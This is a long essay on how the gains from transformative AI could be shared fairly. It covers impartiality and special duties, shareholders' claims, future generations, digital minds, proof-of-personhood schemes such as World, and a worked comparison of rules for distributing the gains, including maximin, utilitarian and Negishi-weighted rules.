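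His own explanation is that everyone has the same general duties to everyone else, and special duties divide the work. If hundreds of people on a beach all swam out to rescue one drowning swimmer, they would get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard's special duty is only everyone's general duty, assigned to one person because she can do it more effectively. In the same way, states have special responsibility for their own citizens because the world's people are better protected if each of them has a particular protector.

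Goodin's argument justifies favouring compatriots only while states protect their own citizens. If a clerical error leaves a hospital patient off every doctor's list, all the doctors become responsible for him. Goodin argues that all states likewise become responsible for refugees, and for anyone else whose state is unwilling or unable to protect them. He holds that other states must not press their own citizens' interests strongly at these people's expense, and that an incapable state should receive help or be reorganized. He concludes that in the present world it is "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong" to put compatriots first.

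A government with no data centres, few engineers and little money for computing power cannot provide its people with the benefits of advanced AI, however honest it is. On Goodin's view, the responsibility then returns to everyone else, but only for benefits that people already had a general duty to provide. That duty plainly covers an AI system that diagnoses tuberculosis where there are no doctors, but probably not one that writes film scripts. Because the responsibility returns to states as a group, each can wait for another to act. Goodin answers that citizens have a duty to organize politically so that their own country does its part.

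Of these accounts, Goodin's seems to fit AI best, because it explains why a Norwegian finance minister should spend most of her time on Norwegians without implying that they matter more than other people. It allows a rich country to serve its own citizens first if everyone else has a capable protector, but for AI, people in much of the world lack one.

### Letting one country lead

Someone could think that all people matter equally and still want one country or alliance to get ahead in AI. People everywhere might be safer if a responsible government built transformative AI before a careless or tyrannical one did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead, partly by restricting rivals' access to chips, and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in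 exchange for their support.

Whether leadership makes people safer depends on how rivals respond. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the coalition wins and 20% if its rival does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 15%. A crash programme that raises the coalition's chance of winning to 70% would reduce the risk to 13%. But if the programme also makes both sides hurry and skip tests, adding three percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 16%, which is higher than it was without the programme. These numbers are invented, but anyone who makes the argument needs some estimate of the same quantities.

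For leadership in AI to serve all people, the leader must be safer than its rivals. It must also have enough of a lead to make its systems safe, and use the time to do so. An agreement with its rivals must be unavailable or less safe. Finally, the leader must share the benefits once it has won, though by then nobody may be able to make it do so. A treaty or an independent fund that it commits to beforehand would be better evidence that it will share them than a statement of good intentions.

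Some behaviour by the leader would count against the argument. A leader that always uses its lead to build more powerful systems is not using it for safety, and one that refuses a slowdown it could verify probably cares about winning for other reasons. Safety is also not a good explanation for withholding medical or educational AI from poor countries that pose no military threat. The argument could justify restricting chips or dangerous models for as long as this lowers the risk for everyone, including people in the rival country, but it gives the leader's citizens no right to a larger share of the profits.

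### What shareholders can claim

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of putting shareholders first in a 1970 essay for *The New York Times Magazine*. He argued that managers work for a company's owners and should run it as the owners wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, a manager who spends profits on social causes is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to use the money, without having been elected to do so. He added that shareholders can give to charity themselves.

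Friedman's argument is mainly about who should decide how profits are shared. He could accept a government taxing AI profits and giving the money away, if it did so through the political process. But if the company leaves sharing to governments, and its government answers only to its own citizens, a farmer in Malawi has nobody to ask for a share. Either one's refusal might be reasonable if the other were willing to help.

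Friedman also made an exception for organizations set up for another purpose, such as a hospital or a school, whose managers should pursue that purpose instead of profit. An AI company that tells investors from the start that its mission is to benefit humanity is at least partly in this position. Investors who bought shares on those terms have no grounds to complain when managers spend their money on that mission instead of on making a profit. Company law determines whether they, or anyone else, can enforce the terms.

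Shareholders can also argue that they deserve a reward for the risk they took. Suppose investors put $10 billion into an AI company that has one chance in ten of succeeding. They need $100 billion from success to break even on average, and perhaps $200 billion to make the wait and the risk worthwhile. If the company makes them $2 trillion, their risk justifies the first $200 billion, but they need a different argument for the other $1.8 trillion. In practice, nobody knows the true odds, and success can look inevitable in hindsight. That is a reason to be generous when estimating a fair return, but it does not justify an unlimited one.

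People other than shareholders also bear the risks of advanced AI. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, while an accident with a powerful AI system could harm people who invested nothing and never agreed to take part. If bearing risk entitles people to a reward, the girl in Bostrom and colleagues' Azerbaijani village deserves one too, and she had less choice about the risk than the investors did.

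The third argument is that without large profits nobody would build useful AI. This argument is impartial because it defends profits as a means of benefiting everyone, so it justifies only the profit needed to attract investors. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that well-designed institutions could secure returns for inventors and still spread the benefits widely. The argument is also weaker if developers are already moving too fast to be safe, since smaller profits might slow them down.

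Investors may claim a return that reflects the risk they took and is large enough to attract investment, but neither reason entitles them to all the profit above that. The timing of a limit on profits matters for both reasons. If a company announces the limit before it raises money, investors can decide whether the limited return is worth the risk. If it waits until success looks likely, people will have bought shares at prices that already include the enormous profits, and a limit would take money they had good reason to expect. It could still be fair for them to lose some of that money if other people already had a claim to part of the gains, because the company had no right to promise that part to shareholders.

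### Benefits that suit one culture

Miller denies that there is a culturally neutral way to measure whether people in different countries are equally well off. He imagines two villages, one with a football pitch and the other with a tennis court, which seem to have equal sports facilities. But if one village has a school and no church while the other has a church and no school, it is much harder to say whether they are equal, because the answer depends on how much people value education and religion. An AI company that wants to favour nobody faces the same problem when it decides what to provide. If it gives every village a tutor, it favours people who place more value on education.

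Holtug disputes Miller's argument, which has clear limits. A village where children die of measles is worse off than one where they do not, even if the two villages value football differently. Miller himself needs to make some judgement of this kind to define his basic minimum. Cultures disagree more about what makes a good life better, and this is where a single package of benefits is most likely to impose one group's values.

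In his 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel considered whose values AI systems should follow when people disagree. He thought designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, without having to discover which morality is true. Designers could look for principles that everyone already accepts for different reasons, with human rights as a likely source, ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, or combine people's actual opinions through voting or discussion. Gabriel was writing about how AI systems should behave, but the same methods could help to choose which benefits to share.

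People behind a veil of ignorance, who did not know which culture they belonged to, would probably want something with many uses. Money fits well, since a family can spend it on a wedding, a goat or school fees. It is less useful where people can't buy what they need, such as medical care in a village without a clinic, and it favours people who value things that are for sale. A general-purpose AI system also has many uses, but it is less neutral than money because it can favour one culture even if everyone gets the same access, as a medical AI that works only in English does.

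Letting each community choose would correct some of this. A fishing town could ask for storm forecasts and a farming district for help with crop disease. But the people who speak for a community may be the ones who already have power in it. If a council of older men turns down a health service for women, a developer that respects its decision has not been neutral between the men and the women. A government might also prefer surveillance tools to medicine.

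An agreed minimum protects people from this better than local choice does. It could consist of things that nearly everyone wants whatever else they value, such as enough food, basic health care and safety from violence. But a list everyone can accept may be short, which would leave most of the gains from transformative AI undivided. The most promising arrangement is probably to guarantee each individual the minimum and either provide the rest as money or let communities choose its form.

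Cultural disagreement is a good reason for developers to provide different things to different people, but not to provide less to some of them. A company may understand its own culture best and serve it most efficiently, much as states, in Goodin's account, look after their own citizens. That justifies serving its own culture first only if others can serve everyone else, or if the company intends to do so later.

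### Whether strict impartiality is inhuman

In 1793 the philosopher William Godwin imagined having time to save only one of two people trapped in a burning house. In Goodin's version, one is a great public benefactor and the other is your mother. Godwin would have saved the benefactor, and asked what magic in the word "my" could overturn impartial truth. Many readers have taken the example as proof that impartiality is absurd.

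*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of wellbeing among all beings that can feel, is dangerous. If AI systems could turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than humans can, a total utilitarian might give them nearly all the world's resources, or accept a risk of human extinction to create more of them. The commentary instead recommends Eigenism, a theory in which people care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are.

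The danger comes from combining impartiality with the aim of maximizing a total, so the objection, like Lin's worry about sacrificing a minority, has little force against a promise to benefit each living human. Whether AI systems should count at all is a separate question. Caring more about people close to you doesn't remove the case for sharing either. If a developer gives each stranger one thousandth of the weight he gives himself and adds those weights together, eight billion strangers still count eight million times as much as he does.

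The usual reply to the burning house case is that impartial rules can permit partial acts. "Everyone ought to take care of his own children" is an impartial rule, because it applies to every parent and favours no particular child. It probably also works better for children than a rule telling all adults to divide their attention equally among them. On this view, people choose rules by considering everyone's interests equally, but follow them in daily life without repeating the calculation, so a son can rescue his mother without first estimating the effect on the world.

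The philosopher Bernard Williams thought this view was still wrong about love. In his example, a man who can save either his wife or a stranger has "one thought too many" if he saves his wife because she is his wife and because morality permits it in such situations. Defenders of the two-level view can answer that the man need never have the second thought, which belongs to a discussion, held outside any emergency, of which rules people should have. Williams would not have been satisfied, since he doubted that people's deepest attachments need a justification of this kind, but the answer seems good enough for choosing public rules.

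The reply does not permit every kind of favouritism. A rule that parents look after their own children is fair to all children only if somebody looks after orphans. Goodin also notes that the best arguments for partiality rest on close personal attachments that help make people who they are, and that these arguments apply weakly, if at all, to people who share only a nationality. A parent may therefore save her own child first, but the head of an AI company cannot use the same argument to give his own country the first use of a new medicine, because he has no such attachment to most of his compatriots.

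## Who counts as a beneficiary

A promise to benefit everyone could be owed to persons, households, peoples or states. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh choose persons. They describe human rights as claims that individuals hold against states, corporations and other actors, so a woman can have a claim against her own government as well as against a company abroad. States are more convenient recipients, though, because there are only about 200 of them and each already has a treasury.

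### Persons and those who collect for them

Suppose a fund pays $1 billion to the government of a country with 20 million people, or $50 a person, and the president spends it on a palace. The fund has kept its promise if the beneficiary was the state, but if the beneficiaries were the people, it still owes each of them $50. People can also miss out when nothing is stolen. A government can spend all the money in the region that votes for it, or build clinics with it and cut its own health budget by the same amount to pay for more police. The fund can then confirm that every clinic was built, even though health care is no better than it would have been without the money. Large payments to whoever governs also give people more reason to seize power, much as the right to sell a country's oil does.

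Stateless people, whom no country recognizes as citizens, would get nothing from a scheme that pays governments on behalf of their citizens. Many of the Rohingya from Myanmar are stateless. Each government can say that they are another government's responsibility, as each doctor can in Goodin's example of the patient on nobody's list. People whose government is hostile to them may be even worse off, since it could keep their share or use the list of recipients to find them. And if a government is an enemy of the developer's own country, the developer may refuse to send it anything, although ordinary citizens, such as a teacher in Pyongyang, have done nothing to lose their claim.

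A scheme could try to reach these people through a UN agency, a charity or their phones, or hold their money in trust until they can safely collect it. A trust doesn't help someone who needs medicine this year, and a determined government can block every route.

Paying by household raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If each household gets one payment, a widow who lives alone gets as much as a family of eight, and whoever collects the family's money decides how to spend it. That person may often be a man. According to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*, men are significantly more likely than women to hold official identification in 12 developing economies, by up to 20 percentage points in Niger.

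A people can be the right unit for sharing a benefit that its members can only use together, such as a speech system in their language. Even then, the reason to build the system is to help the individual speakers. States, peoples and households are often good channels for a benefit, but a developer who treats them as the beneficiaries can stop before any individual has received anything.

### People not yet born

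"Humanity" can mean the people alive now or the whole succession of generations. Barnett points out in an online forum comment that everyone alive today will die in the normal course of events, while humanity in the second sense will continue. How fast a developer should spend depends partly on which meaning it has in mind.

A $1 trillion fund could give 8 billion living people $125 each. If the fund instead earned 5% a year after inflation for 50 years, it would grow to about $11.5 trillion, enough to give 10 billion people $1,150 each. Someone who counts only the living has to weigh this gain against the losses of everyone who dies before the payment, while someone who counts future people equally has a strong reason to wait. But the same reasoning would apply 50 years later, and again 50 years after that, so no generation would ever receive anything.

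The best reason to spend the money now is that later generations will probably need it less. If AI makes the world much richer, $1,150 may do less for someone in 2076 than $125 does today for someone who lives on less than $3 a day. A war or a corrupt manager could also destroy the fund before then. One compromise is to spend only the returns, which would pay $50 billion a year, or $6.25 a person, for as long as the fund lasts. Spending on a girl's schooling or vaccinations also avoids part of the conflict between generations, because it helps her children too.

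Economists routinely discount future money, and much of this is compatible with impartiality, because a dollar today can earn returns and a richer recipient gains less from a dollar. Discounting people's interests, however, gives them less weight because of when they live, which seems no easier to defend than giving them less weight because of where they live. At 3% a year, a death in 100 years would count about one nineteenth as much as a death today. A discount for the chance that nobody will be left to benefit is easier to justify, but it is probably much smaller. If that chance were 0.1% a year, interests 100 years away would keep about 90% of their weight.

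Choices made now also affect who will be born. *Group prioritarianism* (Hong, 2024) puts numbers on a well-known case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If people conserve their environment, they have a well-being of 100, and so does the next generation. If they exploit it, they have 110, but different people are born, with a well-being of 50. Those people cannot say that exploitation made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

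On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, object that this view gives people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They find weaker versions, which give existing people some extra weight, more appealing.

Transformative AI would change where people work and whom they meet, and therefore which children they have. Benefiting someone normally means making their life better than it would otherwise have been, so a developer could not show that it had benefited children who would not otherwise have existed. It could still promise that whoever is born will have enough for a good life. That promise doesn't commit it to bringing extra people into existence.

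### Animals and digital minds

Neither the companies' promises nor the Asilomar principles on shared benefit mention animals. Yet many animals can suffer, and someone who rejects favouritism towards a country or a race needs a reason for favouring a species. A cow has no use for money, but she could gain from better veterinary care or lose from AI that makes farming more intensive. A developer could at least avoid harming animals, even if it owes them no share of its profits. Sharing benefits in proportion to total welfare would be much more radical. Shulman and Bostrom note that if a mind's capacity for welfare grows more slowly than the resources it needs, insects together may already have far more of that capacity than humans do.

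Here, a digital mind is a computer system with experiences or desires of its own. Hong notes that whether AI can have well-being at all is an open question, then sets it aside for the sake of argument. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built system could be conscious, and argue that its well-being might then take remarkably few resources to produce.

Shulman and Bostrom use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Nozick called such a being a utility monster in 1974, when he objected that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom avoid his term because it might offend the beings in question. They distinguish a super-beneficiary from a being with higher moral status than humans, whose interests would count for more even if they were no stronger than ours. That possibility is more controversial,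 and most of their argument does not need it.

They describe nine ways in which digital minds could get more from resources than humans do:

- **Copying.** Anyone with the hardware can duplicate software quickly, so a few digital minds could come to outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime.
- **Cost of living.** A digital mind needs no food, housing or transport. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 times as much life.
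- **Speed.** A mind on fast hardware might think thousands of times faster than a human and fit thousands of years of experience into one. Hong notes that not everyone agrees this would give it more well-being.
- **More frequent pleasure.** Hunger, boredom and tolerance limit human enjoyment, and a designer could leave them out.
- **More intense pleasure.** An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in a few seconds of fire, but no single meal can gain it as much. Evolution may therefore have made pain stronger than pleasure, which a designer would not have to do.
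- **Easy preferences.** If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars.
- **Strong preferences.** A mind might want things more strongly than any human can, though it is hard to compare the strength of different minds' desires.
- **Achievement, knowledge and friendship.** If these are good in themselves, digital minds might have more of them.
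- **Size.** It would be a coincidence if minds of human size were the most efficient at producing well-being.

Several of these depend on a particular theory of what makes a life go well, but low living costs and copying do not, and those two alone create problems for equal shares.

### Why equal shares per head fail

A fund of $88 trillion could pay 8 billion humans $11,000 each. If 80 billion digital minds have the same claim, everyone gets $1,000 and humans as a group get one eleventh of the money. If each digital mind then makes nine copies of itself, there are 800 billion digital minds, each share falls to about $109, and humans as a group get less than 1%. A person can't live on $109 a year, though a digital mind might live well on it. Competition from such minds could also push wages down to what it costs to run a machine, so people might come to depend on the payment just as it shrank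 to almost nothing.

Dividing the fund so that everyone gains equally would not help because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, it would send the money to whoever can live most cheaply, paying for a year of a digital mind's life instead of a day of a human's. Equal votes would have a similar effect, because digital minds would form a huge majority and could rewrite the rules on property and payments. Hardware owners might also copy digital minds just to collect the copies' shares.

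One response is to exclude digital minds, which people could defend by appealing to the special duties that states claim towards their citizens. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to defend the oppression of other human groups. They suggest as a test that two beings with the same abilities and experiences should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. A preference for members of one's own community would not reliably exclude digital minds, since people may have closer ties to an AI they work with every day than to a stranger on another continent.

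Limits on copying are easier to defend. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely restrict this, or require parents to set aside enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make each person share one vote with their duplicates. A rule that would be fair to humans with these powers is probably fair to digital minds too.

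Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think an ordinary person might find it more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. In a world economy of $100 trillion a year, 0.01% is $1.25 per person. To pay 8 billion people $40,000 a year out of 0.01%, the economy would have to double about fifteen times, compared with roughly six for the 5% that Bostrom and colleagues discussed. The compromise would also have to last. People could design digital minds that want to uphold it, but most people would be uneasy about engineering a child to accept a smaller share in the same way.

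### Hong's group prioritarianism

Hong wanted a theory that values only well-being and still gives humans some of the resources. Such a theory is hard to construct because replacing one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times her well-being, raises both total and average well-being. The replacement is also an improvement under ordinary prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. For example, if a life's value is the square root of its well-being, a human with a well-being of 1 contributes 1, while her ten replacements contribute 10 each, or 100 together. Each further replacement is also an improvement, until no humans are left.

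Hong proposes applying the diminishing scale to groups instead of individuals. He adds up the well-being of all humans and takes, say, the square root. He does the same for all super-beneficiaries and adds the two results. Once the super-beneficiaries have a great deal of well-being, giving them more adds little to the total, so the last few resources do more good if they go to humans.

If super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the best division maximizes √*x* + √(1000*y*), where *x* and *y* are the percentages that go to humans and super-beneficiaries. Humans then get about 0.1%. If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get 0.01%, the same as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. With a logarithm instead of a square root, each group gets half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

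The theory has an advantage over equal shares, because making more copies of a digital mind does not by itself reduce what humans get. But the square root version starts humans off with a very low share, 0.1%. Equal shares per head would bring them down to that level only if there were about 8 trillion digital minds. Nothing in the theory justifies using a logarithm instead, except that it gives humans more.

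How the groups are drawn matters just as much. The theory becomes ordinary utilitarianism if everyone belongs to one group and ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and both permit replacement. Under the logarithm, each group gets an equal share, so if digital minds come in ten distinct kinds, humans get only one eleventh. This could happen, since Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from each other more than a human differs from a cat.

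Hong admits that he has no complete theory of groups. As a rough guide, he suggests that a feature should define a group if it helps to explain vast differences in well-being. This rules out grouping people by the first letter of their surnames, but it seems to allow grouping them by nationality, which explains some of the largest differences among humans. Under the logarithm, Iceland would then get as much as India. Hong also thinks people should use their judgements about fair distribution to decide which groups count. That is a reasonable way to develop the theory, but it weakens the theory as an argument for human survival, because someone who doubted that humans deserve a share could draw the groups differently.

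Hong himself raises another serious problem. A society could consist of a few extremely rich royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Because there are so many poor people, their total well-being can exceed that of the royals. Under the theory, it can then be better to create one more royal with a merely adequate life than to double the well-being of every poor person. Hong suggests that a different way of adding up well-being within a group might avoid this, or that defenders of humanity might have to accept it.

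He also has to keep his theory from counting the world as better just because one group has been split into two, so he treats populations that contain different groups as impossible to compare. But then creating a new group by oppressing bald people would not make the world worse, which he concedes is unattractive. A world with only humans also could not be better or worse than one that had super-beneficiaries as well, so the theory can't be used to decide whether to create them.

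Hong shows that someone who cares only about well-being can consistently keep a place for humans, but his theory doesn't establish how large that place should be. A guaranteed human share and limits on copying look more promising for settling that, especially if people agree on them before anyone has a reason to make billions of copies.

### Paying each person once

A scheme to benefit all living people has to be able to identify them. More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank, down from just over a billion in 2017. Over half are children with unregistered births. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 80% of adults have an ID. About 41% of adults without one say they cannot buy a SIM card, so paying people by phone would miss many of the same people. And 2.9 billion people have no access to a digital ID for online transactions.

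Two billion people, about a quarter of the world's population, have no internet connection, according to the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU (2026). IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports that 93% of people in high-income countries are online, but only 32% in low-income ones, where 57% own a mobile phone. About 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network, so building more masts would not be enough. Many people also need cheaper service, a device or the skills to use it.

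Anyone who designs a payment has to balance missing people against paying some twice. If a scheme paid $100 to each of 8 billion people and 5% collected a second payment, it would waste $40 billion. Requiring official ID would prevent this, but it would withhold $80 billion from the 800 million people who lack it, many of them among the poorest. A promise to benefit each person is a strong reason to tolerate some fraud.

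AI makes fraud easier because software can open accounts that appear to belong to humans. Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to show that an account belongs to a unique human, ideally without revealing who. The best known is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Altman co-founded. World (2025) states that it is building the network "so every human benefits from the age of AI", and describes its digital token as a way to give every human part-ownership.

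To join fully, a person looks into the Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs their irises. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) describes how the system encrypts the record so that the company cannot read it, and the person later uses a phone app to prove that they match it. This requires a visit to an Orb and a phone, which many of the people with no ID do not have. An iris scan can also show only that a different person opened each account, not that the same person still controls it, so someone could sell their login for less than the payments are worth.

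World has so far reached very few people. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reports 12.35 million verified humans in April 2025, out of 26 million who held some form of World ID. In the most recent count, Eightco (2026), an investor in the project, reported more than 18 million by July 2026, or about one person in 450. At this pace, World would need more than 200 years to reach its goal of a billion users. Its recent growth plans also have little to do with paying everyone. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists partners that want to keep bots out of video calls, dating profiles and ticket sales.

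Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects its iris scans. Fortune (2025) reported investigations in Germany and Argentina and bans in Spain and Hong Kong. In October 2025, Colombia's data protection authority ordered World to stop operating there permanently, and Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation* reports that the decision became final in June 2026. OlarteMoure's *Sanction for collecting biometric data without consent* reports that the authority found World had offered people financial incentives for scans without getting their informed consent. Nearly two million people had registered in Colombia. World also had to delete iris templates from its servers, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. The company had told Fortune that it stores no biometric data. World and the authority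 may disagree about whether an encrypted iris code counts as biometric data.

The consent problem would be worse in a scheme that shared AI's benefits. If everyone is entitled to a share but can collect it only after an iris scan, people who refuse the scan lose something they were already owed, and someone living on $3 a day can hardly afford to refuse. A fairer scheme would accept several kinds of proof, such as a birth record, a scan or the word of neighbours, even though each additional kind creates another opportunity for fraud. An adult would have to collect the money for young children, which again raises the problem of who controls it within a household.

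Many benefits can be given out without proof of identity. Hardly anyone wants the same vaccine dose twice, a flood warning costs no more when an extra person hears it, and a clinic can treat whoever comes in. Cash is different because, although it is the most flexible benefit, it is also the one people have the most reason to collect twice.

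## Rules for dividing a gain, compared on one example

A small invented example is enough to compare the main rules for deciding how much each beneficiary should get. Country A has 10 people with an income of $50,000 each, and country B has 30 people with $5,000 each. AI then produces an extra $1,000,000 to divide among these 40 people. To begin with, assume that the gain stays the same size however it is divided, and that everyone within a country gets the same amount.

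### Dividing a million dollars

If each country gets half, the gain is $50,000 per person in A and $16,667 per person in B. This favours neither country, but someone in A gets three times as much as someone in B only because A has fewer people. Equal shares per person give everyone $25,000.

Dividing the gain in proportion to present income gives each person in A $76,923 and each person in B $7,692. This can sound neutral because every income rises by the same 154%, but people in A remain ten times as rich as people in B.

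Maximin, the rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, gives the whole gain to B, or $33,333 per person, because even then incomes there reach only $38,333, still below those in A. Rawls, who made the rule famous, did not apply it between countries.

A sufficientarian would first bring everyone up to a threshold. If the threshold is $15,000, each person in B needs $10,000, which costs $300,000 in total and leaves $700,000 to divide by some other rule. If the rest is divided equally among everyone, each person in A gains $17,500 and each person in B gains $27,500 in total. But giving the whole $700,000 to A, or $70,000 each, would meet the threshold just as well.

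The level of the floor matters too. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* sets it at a third of the median income. Three quarters of the people in the example live in B, so the median is $5,000 and the floor would be $1,667. Everyone already has that much, so the floor would cost nothing.

| Rule | Gain per person in A | Gain per person in B | New income in A | New income in B | Rise in total log utility |
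|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per country | $50,000 | $16,667 | $100,000 | $21,667 | 50.9 |
| Equal per head | $25,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 | 57.8 |
| By present income | $76,923 | $7,692 | $126,923 | $12,692 | 37.3 |
| Maximin | $0 | $33,333 | $50,000 | $38,333 | 61.1 |
| Floor of $15,000, rest equal per head | $17,500 | $27,500 | $67,500 | $32,500 | 59.2 |

### Adding up utility

The last column comes from a social welfare function, a formula that turns everybody's situation into a single score. Let *y*₁ be the first person's income, *y*₂ the second's and so on up to *y*ₙ, and let *u*(*y*) be the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from an income of *y*. The utilitarian score is the sum of everyone's utility:

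*W* = *u*(*y*₁) + *u*(*y*₂) + … + *u*(*y*ₙ)

A prioritarian first applies a function *g* that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root:

*W* = *g*(*u*(*y*₁)) + *g*(*u*(*y*₂)) + … + *g*(*u*(*y*ₙ))

Under maximin, only the lowest utility matters:

*W* = the smallest of *u*(*y*₁), *u*(*y*₂), …, *u*(*y*ₙ)

Economists often use the logarithm of income for *u*. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) calls this choice popular but arbitrary. With logarithmic utility, doubling a person's income adds the same utility whether she started with $5,000 or $50,000. One more dollar adds about 1/*y*, so at the starting incomes it adds ten times as much utility in B as in A.

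Maximizing total log utility therefore means giving each dollar to whoever has the lowest income at that point. That is always someone in B, because raising everyone there to A's level of $50,000 would take $1,350,000, which is more than the gain. So the utilitarian also gives the whole million to B. So does a prioritarian, or anyone who thinks that extra money matters less to the rich and that people benefit from it in the same way. If the gain were $2,000,000, all of them would raise B to A's level and then divide the remaining $650,000 equally among everyone, leaving each person with $66,250.

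In this example, utilitarianism gives the poor as much as maximin does, despite its reputation for neglecting them. The two rules differ only when money does more good for someone who is better off, or when helping the poor makes the total smaller. They also require different information. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, points out that maximin requires only a ranking of who is worse off than whom, while adding up different people's satisfaction requires a common unit. He doubted that such a unit had any clear meaning.

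### Weights that favour the rich

Some economic models multiply each person's utility by a weight before adding up the results. Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, equal one divided by the utility that a person gets from an extra dollar. With log utility, an extra dollar adds 1/*y* to the utility of a person with income *y*, so that person's weight is *y*. Each person in A gets a weight of 50,000 and each person in B a weight of 5,000.

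The weighted sum is highest when one more dollar would add the same amount to it no matter who received it. That amount is 50,000 divided by new income for a person in A, and 5,000 divided by new income for a person in B. The two are equal only if the new income in A is ten times the new income in B. The old incomes plus the gain total $1,650,000, and dividing this in that ratio gives $126,923 to each person in A and $12,692 to each person in B. Dividing the gain in proportion to present income produces the same incomes. The result also holds if log utility is replaced by any fixed power of income with diminishing returns.

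Negishi weights are common in models of climate policy that divide the world into regions. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, lists RICE, MERGE, REMIND and WITCH among the well-known models that use them. Without them, a model that maximizes total utility moves enormous sums from rich regions to poor ones until their incomes are equal. Modellers considered this politically unrealistic and irrelevant to what they were studying. Stanton quotes some who feared that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". The weights prevent such transfers and produce a single global carbon price, which cuts emissions at the lowest cost in dollars.

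Lang compares Negishi weights to "one dollar, one vote", whereas equal weights work roughly like "one person, one vote". He ran the RICE model with both sets of weights and no transfers between countries. Equal weights raised the best uniform carbon price in 2025 by about 15%. When prices could differ between regions, equal weights reduced total emissions by 21%. The uniform price rose mainly because of Africa, which has the most to lose from climate change and would prefer a carbon price more than twice the one the United States would prefer. Negishi weights give less weight to Africans' welfare, and therefore to much of the damage from climate change.

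William Nordhaus, who helped create RICE, has defended the method as a way to simulate competitive markets. Lang quotes him as saying that if the existing distribution of wealth is unacceptable, the maximization is "purely algorithmic" and has no moral force. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but it means nobody can use the result to show how a gain should be divided. Stanton adds that the models are inconsistent, because a dollar counts for less when it goes to richer people in comparisons between generations, but the weights cancel this effect in comparisons between regions.

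In practice, the weights can favour the rich even more than they do in the example. Stanton says modellers first run the model without any transfers, then calculate the weights from the resulting incomes. Suppose A owns the AI system and would keep the whole million. The first run gives people in A $150,000 each and leaves people in B with $5,000 each. Weights based on those incomes make that outcome the best one, so B gets nothing. *Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon, 2026) argues that different assumptions about property rights, from a right to pollute to a right to be free of pollution, justify different weights. For AI, the corresponding assumption is about who owns the gain before it is divided. An economist who uses Negishi weights to study AI has already made that assumption, but a government official who reads only the results may not notice it.

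### The veil of ignorance

One way to choose between rules is to ask which one people would pick behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing whether they lived in A or B. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a version of this test in 1953, before Rawls did. Someone who knows she lives in A may find good reasons to divide the gain by present income, but she has much less reason to favour that rule if she might live in B.

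In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) asks what you would choose if you had a 1/*n* chance of being each of the *n* people in a society. He assumes that a rational person maximizes expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Your expected utility is then *u*(*y*₁)/*n* + *u*(*y*₂)/*n* + … + *u*(*y*ₙ)/*n*, which is the average utility of the society. In the example, you have a one in four chance of living in A and a three in four chance of living in B. Since the population is fixed, the division with the highest average utility also has the highest total, so with log utility you would give everything to B.

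Rawls hides more from the people who choose than Harsanyi does. Harsanyi's chooser can know everything about the society except which person she will be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the people behind Rawls's veil do not even know their own values or their society's history and wealth. They would not know that 30 of the 40 people live in B, so they could not work out their three-in-four chance of living there. Rawls's reason was moral. People's desires depend on the society they grew up in, so in a racist society, a rule that satisfies as many desires as possible will satisfy racist ones too.

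Rawls thought that people in this position should judge each arrangement by its worst outcome when they have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the safest option guarantees them an acceptable life, and the other options could leave them with an unacceptable one. The choice is also permanent, so nobody can recover from a bad result by choosing again. Rawls compared this caution to buying insurance, which is sensible even for people who enjoy taking risks.

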